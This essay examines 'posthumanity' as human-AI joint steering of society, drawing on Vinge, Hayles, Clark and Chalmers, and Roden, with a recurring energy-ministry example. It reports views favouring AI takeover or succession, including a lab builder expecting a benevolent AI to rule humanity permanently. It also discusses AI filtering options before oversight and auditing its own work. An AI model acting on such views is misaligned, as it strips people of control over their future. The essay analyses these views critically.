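# Posthumanity: the idea of a future steered jointly by humans and AI

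## What "posthumanity" means and what steering together would involve

Posthumanity is a condition that comes after the human, though writers have never agreed on what would have to end for it to begin. In the political sense used here, it is a civilisation in which people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the consequential and lasting decisions together, and nobody can separate the human part in those decisions from the AI part. Joint steering is this shared decision-making. Older senses of "posthuman" concern minds, bodies or ideas about human nature, and they still influence this one.

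### From Vinge's "Post-Human era" to the present

Much technological talk of the posthuman goes back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In what he called the "Post-Human era", minds far beyond ours would drive events, and these machines would not be humanity's tools.

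Joint steering already has a small place in Vinge's essay. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence join people to computers. A large network might "wake up" along with its users, or interfaces might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent. Vinge called this path intelligence amplification and proposed projects for it, among them mixed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, decision-support software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving information, and software that would help a group work as a "combination organism". He excluded politics from the last project, warning that in a political setting such automation would simply enforce the power of whoever makes the rules.

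By 2026 some writers were using the word for a condition people are already in. In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) reports the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's view that humans and computational media now form a single framework for thinking and deciding. Gardels adds that this symbiosis "blurs the line of who or what is in control". Unlike Vinge's era, which has nonhuman rulers, Gardels's version has no identifiable ruler. Posthumanity as joint steering applies Gardels's picture only to the decisions that set a society's course.

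Writers currently use "posthumanity" both for a future in which humans share control with AI and for one in which they lose all of it. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres uses the word for transformed versions of human beings who would supplant the biological species. Torres opposes this outcome and thinks much of Silicon Valley wants it. Another of Torres's essays, *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), describes superintelligent AI as "a form of digital posthumanity".

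### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

Two schools of thought with different aims have supplied most of the vocabulary of posthumanity. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human capacities. Critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities, rejects the picture of the human as a separate, self-governing individual who ranks above other beings.

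In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) distinguishes two readings of "posthumanism". The word can be divided as posthuman-ism, which is talk about a being that follows the human, or as post-humanism, which is thought that comes after humanism, the doctrine that gives humans a special nature and rank. Transhumanists belong with the first reading. They look forward to posthumanity as a state no longer bound by our present biology, and for them the open question is how to get there. Critical posthumanists like Herbrechter treat the posthuman mainly as a figure of speech with a political use, which is to remind people that nobody has ever settled what "human" means. Even within the critical school, the prefix is ambiguous, and *Critical Posthumanism Now* (2025) leaves it unclear whether the target is the human or only humanism.

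Joint steering is a claim about who decides, and neither critical posthumanism nor transhumanism implies it. Critical posthumanists stress how deeply humans are entangled with other creatures and with machines, but Herbrechter, who accepts this entanglement, does not welcome AI into government. He warns, "don't trust anyone, be they humans, machines or cyborgs". He argues that AI should assist people and not replace them, and that humans have a special responsibility because they now have to make decisions on behalf of the planet's other inhabitants. A transhumanist who wants a sharper memory and two hundred years of life may be content to leave energy policy to parliament. Joint steering could also come about among people whose bodies and self-image have not changed at all.

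### The five stages of steering

Steering a society takes five kinds of work: setting the agenda, producing options, choosing among them, carrying out the choice, and revising it when the results come in. AI could take part in all five when a government writes a ten-year energy plan, for example. Such a plan has lasting effects because power stations and transmission lines outlast the cabinets that order them.

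Agenda-setting determines which problems the plan has to solve. An AI system could forecast demand, read a decade of outage reports and summarise, say, forty thousand letters from the public. If its summary puts household bills on the first page and rural blackouts on the ninetieth, ministers will write a plan about bills. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), a paper on AI in long-term planning, attributes speed and tireless calculation to machines, and imagination, empathy and ethical judgement to people. That division is hard to maintain here, because ranking the complaints in the letters requires some judgement about which ones matter.

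The same system might then test thousands of mixes of wind, nuclear, gas and storage against past weather, and present three to the cabinet. The selection depends on how the system weighs cost, carbon emissions and the risk of a week in January without enough power. Officials can write those weights down in advance. If they don't, the weights come from the model's defaults or its estimate of what its users want, and the cabinet may never learn that any weights were applied.

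Humans formally make the choice when a minister signs or a parliament votes, but AI might recommend one of the three options, draft the case for it and predict which coalition would pass it. AI might also make small, numerous choices itself, such as which wind farm connects to the grid first or which factory gets paid to cut its demand tonight. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of research, describes a proposal along these lines by Ballandies and colleagues, in which AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) make "micro-decisions" about physical and digital systems under human oversight. Each of these decisions is trivial, but ten years of them may determine which regions get industry.

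Carrying out the plan means handling tenders, permits and contracts and running the grid day to day. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes possible staffing arrangements in which one person directs many AI agents, one AI system serves many people, and mixed groups form and re-form several times a day, with humans still "in the loop". Because no plan covers every case, whoever decides the cases it leaves open is also making policy.

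After three years, somebody has to compare the forecasts with the results and amend the plan. If a single AI system has made the forecast, run the programme and measured the outcome, as may happen, it would be checking its own work. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* raises the same problem about high-stakes decisions in hiring, sentencing and welfare benefits, where AI's involvement makes it unclear who audits the auditors. The results also help determine which problem to work on next, so measuring them wrongly can lead to choosing the wrong problem.

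AI need not take part in all five stages for the steering to be joint. The decision must be consequential and lasting, and its outcome must depend on the judgment of both the people and the AI. Steering is not joint when a cabinet uses a spreadsheet to add its figures, because the spreadsheet exercises no judgment, or when the cabinet signs every page it receives without considering the contents.

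### Three grades of inseparability

A civilisation is posthuman in the sense used here only if humans and AI steer it jointly and are inseparable in doing so. "Inseparable" can mean several things, and the distinction below between practical, functional and constitutive inseparability is original to this report.

Practical inseparability means that humans and AI could separate, but nobody would accept the consequences. For example, an energy ministry that has let its sixty modellers go could rebuild the team, but no minister would accept two lost years and a serious risk of blackouts. Most of the everyday evidence for entanglement is of this kind. Gardels relays Hayles's point that advanced societies could not transport food, fly aeroplanes or run a stock market without computational media. Helbing, whose contribution *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* summarises, similarly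 fears that technology may lock societies in until alternative paths become very difficult to choose. But this dependence is little evidence of who makes decisions, since most countries could not give up electricity either, and nobody thinks electricity helps govern them.

Functional inseparability means that neither humans nor AI could reach the decision without the other. For example, a plan for new power lines might depend on a calculation over the whole grid that no team of officials could do in time without AI. It might also depend on a bargain between two regions over where the lines will run, which people will honour only because their elected representatives struck it.

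This kind of dependence can end. If parliament let AI systems strike such bargains, and the regions accepted them, the officials would become dispensable while the AI remained necessary. Two things can also need each other without becoming one. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) borrows from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda the idea of an "assemblage", a whole whose parts can each exist independently even if the whole cannot continue without them. A ministry and its AI could be an assemblage in this sense.

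Constitutive inseparability means that there is no fact about which part of a decision was the human's and which was the AI's. Suppose the minister and the system have revised the draft together every day for a year. The minister came to care about resilience through those exchanges, the system's proposals shifted with the minister's reactions, and the final plan favours small local grids. If someone could work out from a complete log whose idea the local grids were, the two contributions are separable and the ministry has just kept poor records. The constitutive claim is true only if nobody could work this out from any record. That is hard to establish, because people who fail to trace separate contributions will easily conclude that there were none.

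The three grades are increasingly strong claims about control, but none implies the others. The minister and the AI might produce a plan in which nobody could separate their contributions, even though the ministry could have written a decent plan by itself and could cancel the contract tomorrow. Writers who go from "we could not live without these systems" to "nobody can say who is in control" have moved from practical inseparability to something much closer to the constitutive kind, and the example of the grounded aeroplanes supports only the first claim.

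Humans and AI could be inseparable but very unequal partners. An energy ministry, for example, might be unable to operate without its AI yet have very little influence over it. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper that maps natural, artificial and hybrid forms of cognition, distinguishes how tightly people and AI are coupled from how strong human feedback control is, so control can weaken while the coupling stays tight. The paper warns that, without constraints, such systems risk harmful dependence or a loss of autonomy, and that humans and AI evolving together will not necessarily form a stable larger individual.

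### Tools, takeovers, implants and successors

Joint steering differs from both of the options that public argument tends to offer, AI that serves people and AI that replaces them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew this contrast in a May 2026 post, writing that the company wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". Torres quotes the post in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026).

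People set the ends that a tool serves. The energy ministry's AI stops being only a tool once its ranking of the letters or its choice of three options helps decide what the plan is for. The change may be hard to see from inside the ministry, where the procurement contract will still describe the system as software. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, makes a related point about evolution: because AI first appears as a human-made artefact, people readily understand it as a tool and may miss the moment when it becomes part of something larger.

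An AI takeover would end joint steering by removing the human share, even if the AI were not hostile. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently and described this as better than everyone dying. Under such a ruler, a country might get an excellent energy plan without its citizens having any part in steering.

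Brain implants, which the word "posthuman" calls to mind, change a person but do not determine whether humans and AI steer together. A government could share every decision with AI through ordinary screens, and one whose ministers had implants could still keep AI out of every decision. In *The end of being human*, Hayles similarly sets aside pacemakers and neural implants to concentrate on the bonds between human cultures and computational media, which she regards as the first technologies with cognitive abilities.

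Replacement goes further than takeover, since humans need not survive it. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place in controlling the future. Torres's transformed posthumans would also replace us, but they would be altered continuations of human beings. Joint steering requires that humans still exist and have a say in what happens.

### Four definitions of the posthuman

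Whether joint steering counts as "posthuman" depends on the definition. The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a definition that Roden quotes, requires greater capacities. Roden requires separation from the "Wide Human", the whole network of people and the technologies that depend on them and serve them. A posthuman, for Roden, is something that technical change has taken out of this network, or a descendant of such a thing. Hayles defines it by entanglement. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, asks when humans and AI would form a new evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on traits as a whole. This is not a definition of the posthuman, but it supplies a fourth possible threshold, which AI could fail to meet even while coordinating much of human affairs.

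The more tightly the ministry and its AI depend on each other, the better they meet Hayles's test for posthumanity, and the further either of them is from meeting Roden's, which requires leaving the network he describes.

| Writer | What marks the change | Does joint steering qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology | Not by itself; the people involved may have ordinary capacities |
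| Roden | Separation from the network of people and their technologies | No; both partners remain inside the network |
| Hayles | Entanglement with computational media in thinking and deciding | Yes; present societies already qualify |
| Rainey | Humans and AI reproduce and pass on traits as one unit | Not by itself; shared decisions are not shared reproduction |

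## The view that people are already posthuman

Hayles thinks people are already posthuman. In her view, they think and decide together with machines and other living things, and the self-governing individual who might have steered the future alone never existed. If she is right, steering the future jointly does not require a breakthrough in AI, because societies already do it.

### Hayles's argument

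Hayles first made her case in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), where she used "posthuman" to mean the end of one conception of the human, not the end of humanity. That conception came from liberal humanism, the Enlightenment doctrine that people are rational individuals who have free will and own their bodies and labour. Hayles thought it had fitted, at best, the small part of humanity with the wealth, power and leisure to live that way. In an interview with Damiani, *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), she recalled trying mainly to describe what the posthuman was turning out to be, while expressing some hope about what it might become. She dreaded people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories" and hoped for people who accept that they have bodies and live in an environment.

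Hayles has since added a theory of mind that starts from things people do without thinking about how, such as sitting in a chair or bringing a fork to the mouth. In *Unthought* (2017) she called the processes that handle such actions nonconscious cognition and argued that conscious thought is only a small part of what human minds do. Nonconscious cognition works faster than consciousness and can interpret signals too noisy for consciousness to make sense of. It passes some of them on to consciousness, and those that consciousness ignores die out after about half a second. Hayles distinguishes this from Freud's unconscious, which consists of material that consciousness has repressed. Nonconscious cognition evolved before consciousness and stays in constant contact with it.

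If people can have cognition without consciousness, so can other things. Hayles defines cognition as the ability to sense information from the environment, interpret it, and act on it in contexts that connect it with meaning. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from a toxin meets this definition, as do plants and clams. In her view, computational media do too, so AI is cognitive whether or not it has any experiences. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Hayles could accept this common objection without changing her view that AI is cognitive.

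Hayles argues that decisions emerge from what she calls cognitive assemblages, networks of humans, other living things and machines through which information, interpretations and choices flow. Agency is distributed across these networks, and she told Damiani that it would be "a disastrous mistake" to think human agency is the only kind involved. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she develops this idea into an "integrated cognitive framework" that includes humans, nonhuman life and some computational media, including AI.

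Gene editing is one of Hayles's main examples. Bacteria defend themselves by copying pieces of an invading virus's DNA, which they later use to attack the virus. Scientists have adapted this mechanism, known as CRISPR-Cas9, to repair mutations that cause disease, and have used it to treat sickle cell anaemia. Catherine Bowden, who reviewed *Bacteria to AI* for the British Society for Literature and Science, explains that Hayles sees this as a joint achievement of human and bacterial cognition, which neither could have managed alone.

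Hayles then returns to the liberal individual and criticises each of its main features. Nonconscious cognition doesn't reason by syllogism, so people are less rational than the liberal individual was supposed to be. It is also unclear how much free will anyone has inside an assemblage full of other influences, or whether a human being is an individual at all, since every human body is also a community of microbes (biologists call the whole a holobiont). She doesn't reject the liberal individual entirely, and she counts the change from serf to wage labourer as a real improvement. But she adds, following the scholar Lisa Lowe, that the leisure of middle-class English people depended on the servitude of others on plantations. She most wants to abandon the belief that superior cognition entitles humans to dominate other species, which she holds partly responsible for the ecological crisis.

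Hayles concedes that when Tolstoy's Anna Karenina throws herself under a train, we have to call this her own decision, made as an individual, even though the microbes in her body die with her. Hayles rejects the idea that nobody can draw a boundary around an organism, because it ignores the ways in which species do act as individuals. She settles on a midway position in which people sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as holobionts.

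Her reason for the concession is odd, since harm to the microbes doesn't show that they had no influence. Voters sometimes help elect governments that ruin them. But the concession seems right, and it limits what the rest of the argument can prove. If some decisions inside an assemblage belong to one member, then finding an assemblage doesn't show who made a given decision. An energy minister who learned everything she knows about the grid from an AI planning system still makes her own decision if she cancels the system's contract against its forecasts.

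Gene editing raises a similar problem. Even if Hayles is right that the technique needed bacterial cognition, the bacteria had no part in choosing sickle cell anaemia as a disease to treat. They contributed to what people could do, but steering is about what people decide to do. If cognition is defined broadly enough to include clams, it is easy to show that nonhuman cognition is involved throughout human affairs, but for the same reason we can learn very little from that finding alone about who governs.

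### Gardels on being "inseparably joined"

Gardels turned Hayles's theory into a claim about the present. He presents it as an exercise in what Confucian philosophy calls rectification, naming things for what they actually are. Gardels thinks the common question of whether humans will be able to control AI assumes that people know what "human" means. Following Hayles, he argues that people are already posthuman because they are "inseparably joined" to computational media in one cognitive framework, in which chips, routers and other devices now control and process the information they live by.

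Gardels places this condition some way along a continuum towards the Singularity, which he describes as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines. He cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who says that the Singularity has already begun, that it proceeds by small steps without crossing a threshold, and that people will see its full shape only in retrospect. If Kelly is right that only hindsight can confirm the change, it is hard to see how anyone could know in 2026 that it has gone far enough to need a new name.

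The list of devices is also too broad. An AI system that ranks the public's letters to a ministry influences what the ministry decides, while a router that carries its email affects only whether messages arrive. Hayles's own framework covers only some computational media, and the best case that people are already inseparable from such media would rest on those that interpret information.

*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, reaches a similar conclusion from the origins of AI. It describes the merger of humans and AI as "not a future prospect but a present reality" because large language models are built from human thought and reason in human concepts. This account of the models' origins is fair, but it doesn't follow that humans and AI make decisions jointly. A student, for example, may have learned all her concepts from her teachers and still decide how to vote without them.

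### Haraway's cyborg and Stiegler's tools

Hayles draws on older work about humans and technology, including Donna Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985). Haraway, a theorist of science and feminism, argued that the people of the late twentieth century were already cyborgs, or hybrids of organism and machine. She held that the lines between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and the physical and the non-physical had broken down. Her purpose was political. Women and workers had suffered from theories about what was natural, and a cyborg has no pure nature that such theories could invoke.

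Hayles makes more use of Haraway's later idea of sympoiesis, or "making together". Haraway adapted the term from autopoiesis, "self-making", which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used to describe how a living system continually produces itself. Sympoiesis shifts the emphasis from the system to its partners. Hayles thinks this helps explain how an organism can act sometimes as an individual and sometimes as part of a collective.

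Hayles takes the claim that humans and their tools made each other from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. In her summary to Damiani, *Homo sapiens* emerged from earlier hominids through their interactions with technology. The control of fire led to large changes in the jaw and tongue, which made human language possible. If that is correct, hominids were using technology before they became fully human.

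Stiegler's claim is good evidence against the idea that human nature was undisturbed by technology until recently. It is weaker support for joint steering, because people and a technology can shape each other even when the technology makes no choices. Fire, for example, reshaped human bodies over a very long time.

### The extended mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that the mind sometimes extends beyond the skull. This philosophical argument is about individual acts of thought, and it bears more directly on decision-making.

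Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape through 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players use the button to work out whether a shape will fit as well as to put it in place, so they do some of their thinking by turning the shape on the screen. Clark and Chalmers propose a general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, that anything in the world that does a job we would call cognitive if it happened in the head is part of the cognitive process.

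Clark and Chalmers's best-known case concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a twin of Otto whose brain and body are exactly like his, but whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to the wrong street, so they conclude that at least one of his beliefs must lie partly outside his head.

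Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the case clear:

- Otto rarely acts without the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. They saw no reason in principle why another person couldn't play the notebook's part, and suggested a spouse, or a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. They also concluded that Otto himself, and not just his memory, extends into the notebook.

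A heavy user of an AI assistant in 2026 easily meets the first two conditions of this test. The fourth fails whenever the assistant produces something new, because nobody can already have accepted an answer that didn't exist. The third requires the user to believe what the assistant produces without questioning it, so on this account a minister who questions every forecast keeps the system outside her mind. But if she signs everything unquestioned, she has stopped steering, so much the same habits that would make AI part of her mind would also remove her from the decision.

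Using the extended mind to support posthumanity raises a further difficulty. If the notebook is part of Otto, then Otto alone found the museum. By the same reasoning, a minister and her AI would be one enlarged human decision-maker, not two parties who steer together. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the field, quotes Clark's similar view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", with the brain as its core and most active element. The review also considers the reverse arrangement, in which a machine does the thinking and humans extend it, but that too has only one thinker.

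### Generative AI as part of the self

Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that building hybrid thinking systems is "our basic nature" and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. On this view, people who think with a chatbot are doing what humans have long done with other tools.

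Others think generative AI needs categories of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for a process between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended creation, which brings in outside processes. For example, a minister might type half a sentence about rural power supply and keep the ending the system offers because it seems to be what she meant, though she may not have meant it until she read it. Otto's notebook never offers him new content like this, since it only returns what he put in. Decisions in which nobody could separate the human's part from the machine's, if any exist, are probably more like the minister's sentence than like Otto's walk.

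*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) goes further and argues that AI should count as a component of the individual human mind. It describes AI as a tool, a social agent or part of the self, and argues that the third view changes what AI safety requires. Most safety research treats AI as an outside agent that people must constrain. The paper instead proposes that researchers design the human-AI pair as a whole, so that each side regulates the other, which it calls cognitive co-regulation. People would set goals and make value judgements while AI found patterns and explored alternatives.

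Proponents rely on a proposal by Chiriatti and colleagues known as System 0. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 0 would come before both, because AI filters the information and options that reach a person. A recommendation system, for example, infers what someone likes and selects what they see next, and their later preferences form around that selection. Oversight that begins when a person starts to deliberate would come too late to catch this influence. An energy minister could carefully examine three options without learning about a fourth that AI had filtered out.

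Gutoreva and colleagues are open about how little of this anyone has tested. They say that nobody has directly validated their framework, that System 0 is still a theoretical proposal, and that without suitable experiments the framework describes and does not explain. They do suggest a measure, the mutual information between human and AI decisions over repeated interactions. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *D* stands for the minister's decisions and *R* for the system's recommendations, then

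I(D; R) = H(D) − H(D | R)

where H(D) is the uncertainty about her decisions in bits, and H(D | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendations are known. Suppose that she approves half of all projects and that the recommendations predict her choice every time. Then the first term is 1, the second is 0, and the mutual information is one bit per decision, the highest possible score. But she would get the same score if she copied the system, if the system had learned to predict her, if both followed the same opinion poll, or if she always did the opposite of what it recommended. The measure detects a connection and can't show that two minds have become one.

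The idea of co-regulation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Two things can regulate each other only if they are distinct enough to resist each other. Gutoreva and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they want people to keep their "cognitive boundaries" and warn against cognitive surrender, in which someone hands over judgement without reflection. They may have described a close partnership more than a shared self, and a partnership is nearer to joint steering.

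### Does coupling make something part of a mind?

The arguments from the Otto case to *AI as Part of Self* all infer, from a tool's close causal connection to a person, that the tool is part of that person's mind or self. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. They mock it by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They also point out that nerve cells connect to muscles and make them contract but are not part of the muscles.

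Adams and Aizawa argue that to be part of a mind, a thing must have the right nature as well as the right connections. They propose that cognitive processes involve "nonderived content". A stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does, so its meaning is derived. A thought about a tree needs no such agreement to be about a tree. The entries in Otto's notebook have only derived meaning. Adams and Aizawa allow that minds could in principle extend beyond the brain, but hold that human minds in fact don't.

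Clark answers Adams and Aizawa with a riddle in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. He asks why a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. Like a notebook, the neuron doesn't think, but nobody doubts that it is part of a system that does. Clark says he never meant that coupling makes a notebook cognitive in itself, only that reliable, trusted coupling makes it part of a larger cognitive system. He argues that Adams and Aizawa also need coupling to explain why a given part belongs to one mind and not another.

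Clark's answer deals with the pencil but leaves open which couplings are of the right kind. Kirchhoff (2014), in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that the parity principle leads either to "cognitive bloat", where the mind includes far too much, or to a deadlock over how finely to describe what a part does. If memory is just storing and retrieving information, then Otto's notebook qualifies and so might a library. If it includes the detailed way human brains forget and confuse things, the notebook does not qualify. Kirchhoff finds a similar dilemma in later theories that stress how tools complement the brain instead of copying it. *AI as Part of Self*, which divides labour between human judgement and machine computation, seems to face the same problem.

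In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher reject the charge of fallacy but set a stricter condition. A mind spreads across a coupled system only if the system does something meaningful and, as a whole, takes responsibility for it. When an energy forecast goes wrong, the minister may apologise and the supplier may retrain the model, but each is dealing with its own part of the failure. For the ministry and its AI to count as one thinker, the combination would have to treat the error as its own and correct it.

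AI has made part of Adams and Aizawa's case out of date. They pointed out that brains could handle language, recognise faces and drive cars while consumer electronics could not, and took this as evidence that the two process information differently. AI systems now do all three. They may well work differently from brains, but a gap in these abilities can no longer be used as evidence. The condition about content still stands, though it is disputed whether a language model's internal states mean anything without human convention. Even if they do, this might not help the case for the extended mind much, because the system could then be a thinker in its own right, and the minister's dealings with it would resemble a conversation between two minds.

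Clark could be entirely right without people already being posthuman. He stresses that he and Chalmers argued only that minds would extend in easily imaginable circumstances, and left open how often this actually happens. Outsiders can also sometimes trace the role of one part of a single system, as neuroscientists do when they work out what the visual cortex contributes to the monkey's brain. So if a minister and her AI formed one cognitive system, it might still be possible to separate their contributions to the energy plan.

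### Whether AI is like other nonhumans

Hayles's framework puts AI in the same broad category as bacteria, plants and people. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) argues that this sort of description puts the thinking in the wrong place. Guest says AI is best seen as a relationship between people and technology in which artefacts *appear* to do human cognitive work. Examples range from the abacus to the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake workers. Human cognition is involved in every case, and Guest argues that hiding it distorts both cognitive science and engineering.

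Guest and Hayles agree that humans and machines are thoroughly entangled, but disagree about whether the machine is a second party. On Guest's view, a model's summary of letters to the energy ministry draws on the thinking of the letter-writers and the model's builders, and the minister is entangled with those people through the machine. That would mean there is a great deal of hidden human steering but no joint steering with AI. This view is a useful corrective, but it has trouble with cases where no person made the relevant judgement. If the system puts rural blackouts on page ninety, and neither the letter-writers nor the engineers chose or foresaw that order, tracing the human labour behind the summary won't explain who set the priority.

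Another criticism comes from within posthumanism. *Humanism strikes back?* (2025) argues that many posthumanist scholars have been too quick to welcome AI for unsettling humanist ideas. It distinguishes "post-dualist self-development" from "technical self-development", and holds that technical development without human supervision differs in kind from the other forms of agency posthumanists find in the material world. Scholars who miss this difference may end up promoting technologies that revive humanism and human-centred expansion.

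Posthumanists spent decades criticising the ideal of a rational, independent agent who masters the world around him. A company that sells an AI agent able to pursue goals by itself is, in a sense, selling that ideal. The comparison with microbes also obscures an important difference in power. Nobody owns the bacteria in the minister's gut or can change how they all behave at once, but the planning system's supplier can change its behaviour with a software update. An account of distributed agency that leaves out the supplier will misdescribe who influences the plan.

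Hayles distinguishes AI from living things such as microbes. She told Damiani that a language model picks probable words and has no need to breathe, so it has no grasp of how speech and emotion connect in a human body. She compares talking to one with communicating with aliens. But these differences concern embodiment, whereas *Humanism strikes back?* is about how AI develops and what purposes it ends up serving. A framework built around cognition can easily overlook both.

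### Can "posthuman" name a new era?

Hayles argues that no human being was ever a self-contained individual, and that computational media, as the first technologies with cognitive abilities, have now changed how people think and decide. Gardels relays both claims, writing that the notion of human autonomy has never been true and is "even less true today".

The historical claim can't identify a point at which people became posthuman. A Roman senator had gut bacteria, thought with the help of wax tablets and lived off the labour of slaves. If that makes him posthuman, the word doesn't distinguish 2026 from any other year. Herbrechter objects to the idea of a transition for a different reason. He calls it a "facile" understanding of posthumanism to believe that "we" used to be human and are now becoming posthuman through technology, and says that this is really transhumanism. His criticism applies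 more to Gardels's headline than to Hayles, who rejects the transhumanist hope of uploading human consciousness to a machine.

Hayles argued in 1999 that a *conception* of the human had ended. That could mark an era in the history of ideas, but such an era might begin without any change in who steers the future. Conversely, an energy ministry might share every important choice with AI while everyone who worked there still believed in the free and rational individual.

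Hayles might instead defend the word as a choice of frame. *Bacteria to AI* discusses a project that places digital sensors in forests. One can describe this as putting the forest inside a digital system, or as putting digital devices inside the forest, which then looks like a vast analogue computer. Hayles thinks each description leads to different ethical demands and that the choice is never neutral. Similarly, one can describe an AI system as part of a ministry or a ministry as part of an AI network. But if both frames fit the same facts, choosing the posthuman one can't be evidence that anything has changed.

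Hayles also says that human evolution is now more tightly bound up with technology than ever before, and that from now on it will be inseparable from the evolution of AI. This could support talk of a new era, because AI, unlike fire or notebooks, can interpret information and act on it. The era would then begin when machine interpretation started to shape a society's lasting decisions, and dating it would require evidence about those decisions.

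The long history of humans using tools may even be a reason not to adopt a new word. Gardels wrote in another Noema essay that people continually remake what it means to be human through technology and culture. If the word "human" already covers both the creatures who tamed fire and the people who learned to write, it could presumably also cover people who govern with AI.

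## The view that a threshold has still to be crossed

The philosopher David Roden and the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey each describe a threshold that entanglement between people and AI does not cross by itself. For Roden, the posthuman begins when some product of human technology no longer needs human society. Rainey asks when humans and AI would become a single evolving unit, which would require AI to become part of how humans reproduce. An AI system that moves towards one threshold usually moves away from the other.

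### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden's general position, which he calls speculative posthumanism, is that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical change. This is only a claim about what is possible. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) says that confusing it with the ethical programme of transhumanism is an "egregious mistake".

For Roden, the humanity that posthumans would leave is the Wide Human, his network of people and their technologies, which also includes cities, languages and legal codes. He does not think they would be leaving a human essence, since nobody knows what that would be. He includes technology because it helped to make people what they are. Dairy farming, for example, favoured adults who could digest milk, so early herders unwittingly changed their descendants' bodies. An individual thing, such as a toothbrush,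 a mobile phone or a pet pig, is a wide human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to the network's operation. Members of *Homo sapiens* are wide humans too, and Roden also calls them "narrowly human".

Posthumans might come from any part of this network, so Roden needs an idea of descent that covers machines as well as children. He defines "wide descent" in two steps:

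1. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process that a part of the Wide Human caused.
2. Something is also a wide human descendant if it results from such a process that another wide human descendant caused.

If engineers build an AI that designs a second AI, which designs a third, all three are wide human descendants, although no person designed the last two.

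Under the disconnection thesis, such a descendant is posthuman if it or one of its ancestors has left the Wide Human through technical change. Roden compares leaving to an animal going "feral", because whatever leaves has become able to function and replicate outside the human network. In 2018 he explained that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise every discarded phone would be posthuman, and that an agent must at least be a system that maintains itself.

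An energy ministry's AI planning system is a wide human by this definition, because it depends on engineers, data centres and electricity and contributes forecasts. Roden wrote in 2013 that AI had not disconnected, because it needed people to build and maintain it and human artefacts to power it. This is still true in 2026. A jointly steered civilisation is therefore not posthuman in Roden's sense, however evenly people and AI share the decisions. An AI that did disconnect would probably stop taking part in human decisions, and so would no longer share in the steering.

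Roden's threshold doesn't depend on who has power. An AI dictator that needed human technicians to replace its burnt-out chips would still be a wide human. A self-repairing machine on the seabed could be posthuman even if it had never influenced a human decision.

The definition does not handle parasites well. Suppose a program copies itself onto other people's computers and contributes nothing to the network. It therefore fails the condition for being a wide human, but it could not survive outside the network either. Roden could fix this by making dependence on the network enough for membership, which would fit what he says about AI.

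### Why Roden's definition is neutral about value

Roden objects that Bostrom's definition, which requires greater capacities, would leave out some beings that technology might produce. The Borg in *Star Trek* have formidable collective intelligence, but they get it by suppressing each member's ability to reflect and choose. Roden also imagines people who share a rich form of thought without language and eventually lose the ability to have beliefs that a sentence could express. It is hard to say whether this would be an enhancement, since they would have lost a central human capacity and gained an entirely new one. But they might no longer be able to take part in human society, and the two groups could separate as newly isolated species do.

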